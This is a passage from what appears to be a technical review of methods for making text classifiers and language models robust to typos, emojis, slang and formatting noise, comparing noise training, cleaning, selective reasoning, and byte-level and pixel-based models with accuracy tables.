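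The same program generated the training and test noise, so the gain on real errors could be smaller. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the misspelling rate, it would be at most about 0.3 points on typical posts. Such a small gain would still be worth having if accuracy on clean text does not fall, and the audit's evidence on that point is better than the Amazon study's.

Training on altered text can also stop a model from relying on a shortcut. In the audit, a version of Laya fine-tuned to separate fake from real Portuguese news scored about 98%. Removing punctuation from the test articles lowered its score by 34 points, because fake articles in this dataset contain more exclamation and quotation marks. A version trained on text without punctuation or capitals scored 93% on such text, compared with 61% for the original. On unaltered articles, it scored 91%, compared with 98% for the original.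 The version trained on altered text is probably the better choice for someone who expects differently formatted posts.

### Typos and wrong labels in the training data

Training posts from social media already contain typos, and developers may wonder whether to remove them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) suggests that this is unnecessary. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 7B after corrupting 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested them on clean text. One kind of corruption put typos in about 10% of an example's words, and another replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The results for the sentiment of Yelp reviews, in percent, were:

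| Model | Clean training | Typos, 20% | Typos, 40% | Wrong labels, 20% | Wrong labels, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

Typos changed accuracy by less than half a point in every case, while wrong labels in 40% of the examples lowered it by 9 to 37 points. Across the study's three tasks (sentiment classification, question answering and translation), typos raised the score in 12 of 27 cases, and in only 2 of the 9 for sentiment. According to the study, typos mostly improved performance, but a fairer reading is that typos in the training data did no harm. Because all the test texts were clean, the study can't show whether those typos made the models more robust.

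Noise augmentation can do harm by creating wrong labels, since a corrupted text may no longer fit its original label. Deleting words is more likely to cause this than adding typos. A developer should read a sample of the corrupted texts before training on them.

### Noise training compared with cleaning

Whether training on noisy text works better than cleaning it depends on how the tokeniser handles the noise. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) compared the two on language inference, using pairs of sentences about photographs. Aluguvelly replaced words with emojis, added slang fillers such as "no cap" and "tbh" to the end of a sentence, or used informal synonyms. One remedy was to add altered copies of about half the training examples, and the other was to reverse the changes with a cleaning program before classification. The table gives the accuracy of ELECTRA-small,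 a 14-million-parameter model with a BERT-style tokeniser.

| Remedy | Clean | Emojis | Fillers | All changes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| Noise in training | 89.4 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 84.5 |
| Cleaning | 89.1 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| Both | 89.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |

This tokeniser replaces most emojis with its "unknown" marker, so the model can't learn what they mean through training, whereas cleaning replaces them with words. The tokeniser preserves filler words such as "deadass", but the model treats them as evidence. It often labelled "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a sentence that implied it. Training on text with fillers taught the model to ignore them.

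Aluguvelly concludes that cleaning works better than noise training for emojis in both models tested, but for the larger one, RoBERTa-large, both methods raised accuracy on sentence pairs with emojis from 85.1% to 92.7%. This supports the explanation about tokenisers, because RoBERTa-large's tokeniser keeps an emoji's bytes. If the emoji reaches the model in some form, training can teach the model to use it.

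The comparison makes both remedies look better than they are, because the noisy training examples and the cleaning program used the same word lists as the test. The cleaning program would miss new slang, and people on social media more often add emojis to a sentence than replace its nouns with them. Still, combining the remedies did not hurt performance on clean text, and it raised the tiny ELECTRA model well above zero-shot GPT-4o mini on text with all the changes (88.9% compared with 81.6%).

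### Remedies for prompted models

Developers often can't retrain a prompted classifier, and those who can may gain little from training it on noisy instructions. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) altered up to 100% of the instructions used to train four models, using six kinds of change, including misspellings. On exam questions with altered instructions, the models trained entirely on altered instructions scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those trained on clean ones. The study also differs from a prompted classifier, where the developer writes the instructions and the noise is in the post.

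Lee and Lee tried a different remedy on Korean exam questions. They trained a small logistic regression to recognise, from a model's internal activity, whether a question contained typos. Questions that it flagged went to a slower mode in which the model reasoned step by step before answering, and the rest received a direct answer. Given a damaged and a clean question, the detector scored the damaged one higher 91 to 94% of the time, even for a kind of typo missing from its training data. These are the accuracies of A.X Light, one of the four models, in percent:

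| Method | Clean | Neighbouring key | Letters out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.5 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Warning about typos in the prompt | 50.8 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Automatic correction first | 49.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Reasoning on every question | 57.1 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Reasoning only when flagged | 49.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Reasoning only on flagged questions produced about 37% less output than reasoning on every question, averaged over the four models, and kept much of the gain on damaged text. But the gain came mainly from the reasoning itself, which also helped on clean questions. With selective reasoning, A.X Light scored higher on questions with letters out of order than on clean ones, because it reasoned on few of the clean ones. Lee and Lee's detector beat a random choice of the same number of questions by 0.8 to 2.3 points at the heaviest noise and by almost nothing at the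 lightest.

The remedy may not work for posts. Choosing a label usually takes less reasoning than answering an exam question, and in Delaunay's tests a model that had to give reasons changed its labels more often. The detector also needs access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't provide. Another form of routing could still be useful. For example, an emergency service could have a person read posts that look damaged.

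Warning the model about typos is an unreliable alternative to these methods. On Korean maths problems, the warning lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy on clean text from 34% to 18%.

### Models that read characters or bytes

A byte-level model reads the stored bytes of a text one at a time instead of using a list of word pieces, so replacing one English letter with another changes exactly one byte, and an emoji never becomes an "unknown" marker. The main evidence that this approach helps is that CANINE, a character-level model, lost less quality to wrong letters than models with ordinary tokenisers did.

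Reading characters or bytes directly makes the input longer. The flood post has 73 characters and takes 76 bytes, while an ordinary tokeniser would probably cut it into 20 to 25 tokens. A standard transformer relates every unit to every other, so three to four times as many units produce roughly 9 to 16 times as many pairs to process. This is manageable for posts on X but takes a lot of computation for long Reddit posts. The increase is larger in scripts such as Korean, where each syllable block takes three bytes.

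Newer designs shorten the input inside the model. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), one part of the network processes the characters of each word and another works with whole words. When the researchers altered 10% of the characters in each word, this model lost less accuracy than one with an ordinary tokeniser. When they put the prompt in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one.

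*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces H-Net, which learns where to group bytes, and compares several designs given the same training data and computation. The test, HellaSwag, asks a model to choose the most plausible ending of a short scene from four options. The researchers altered the text in five ways, such as adding spaces, dropping letters or writing everything in capitals, and computed

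$$\text{robustness}=100\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy on altered text}-25}{\text{accuracy on clean text}-25}$$

The score is the percentage of a model's advantage over guessing that remains when the text is noisy. A model with an ordinary tokeniser scored 20, and the byte-level model SpaceByte++ scored 36. A version of H-Net scored highest.

Most of SpaceByte++'s advantage came on text in capitals, where it was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary model. On text with missing letters, the scores were 30.9% and 29.9%, both not far above chance. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a modified H-Net. A version with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on text in capitals, compared with 29.6% for Llama 3.2, but a smaller version scored only 28.0% on text with missing letters. Byte-level reading therefore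 helps with posts written in capitals, but the evidence that it helps with heavy typos is much weaker.

Byte-level models can also be weaker on clean text. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compares models with 7 billion parameters on writing code. The byte-level model solved 26.2% of the tasks and the ordinary one 32.9%. However, the byte-level model solved all five altered versions of 18.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary one. A third model, trained mostly on compressed text, scored 32.9% and 19.1% on these two measures, so the weakness on clean text may be avoidable. The largest differences came from changes to spacing and indentation, which matter more in code than in posts.

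Training such models from scratch is expensive, so researchers have begun converting existing token-based models instead. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trains a byte-level model to imitate a token-based one. The converted version of Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate than the original on several kinds of altered text.

### Reading text as an image

PIXEL converts text into an image and reads small patches of it, so a misspelled word still looks much like the right one. In the most direct 2026 test on noisy classification, *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned PIXEL, BERT and RoBERTa on 24,000 clean film-review sentences, then added MulTypo's keyboard errors to the test sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent by the share of words with a typo.

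| Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |

PIXEL lost only three points at the heaviest noise, while BERT lost almost 19. Typos lengthened BERT's input by up to 30% but left the length of PIXEL's almost unchanged. However, PIXEL started so far behind that it overtook BERT only at a noise rate somewhere between 20% and 40%, and it never overtook RoBERTa. RoBERTa also stayed ahead at every noise rate on language inference. Choosing a model by the size of its drop would therefore favor PIXEL, even though RoBERTa made fewer mistakes on every version of the test.

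PIXEL also needs more labelled data than BERT, which is a serious drawback for a small organisation. With 2,000 training sentences, PIXEL averaged 66% on clean text, while BERT averaged 90%. Its training was also unreliable. In ten runs on 24,000 sentences that differed only in their random seed, two reached only about 68%, while the other eight reached 86 to 88%.
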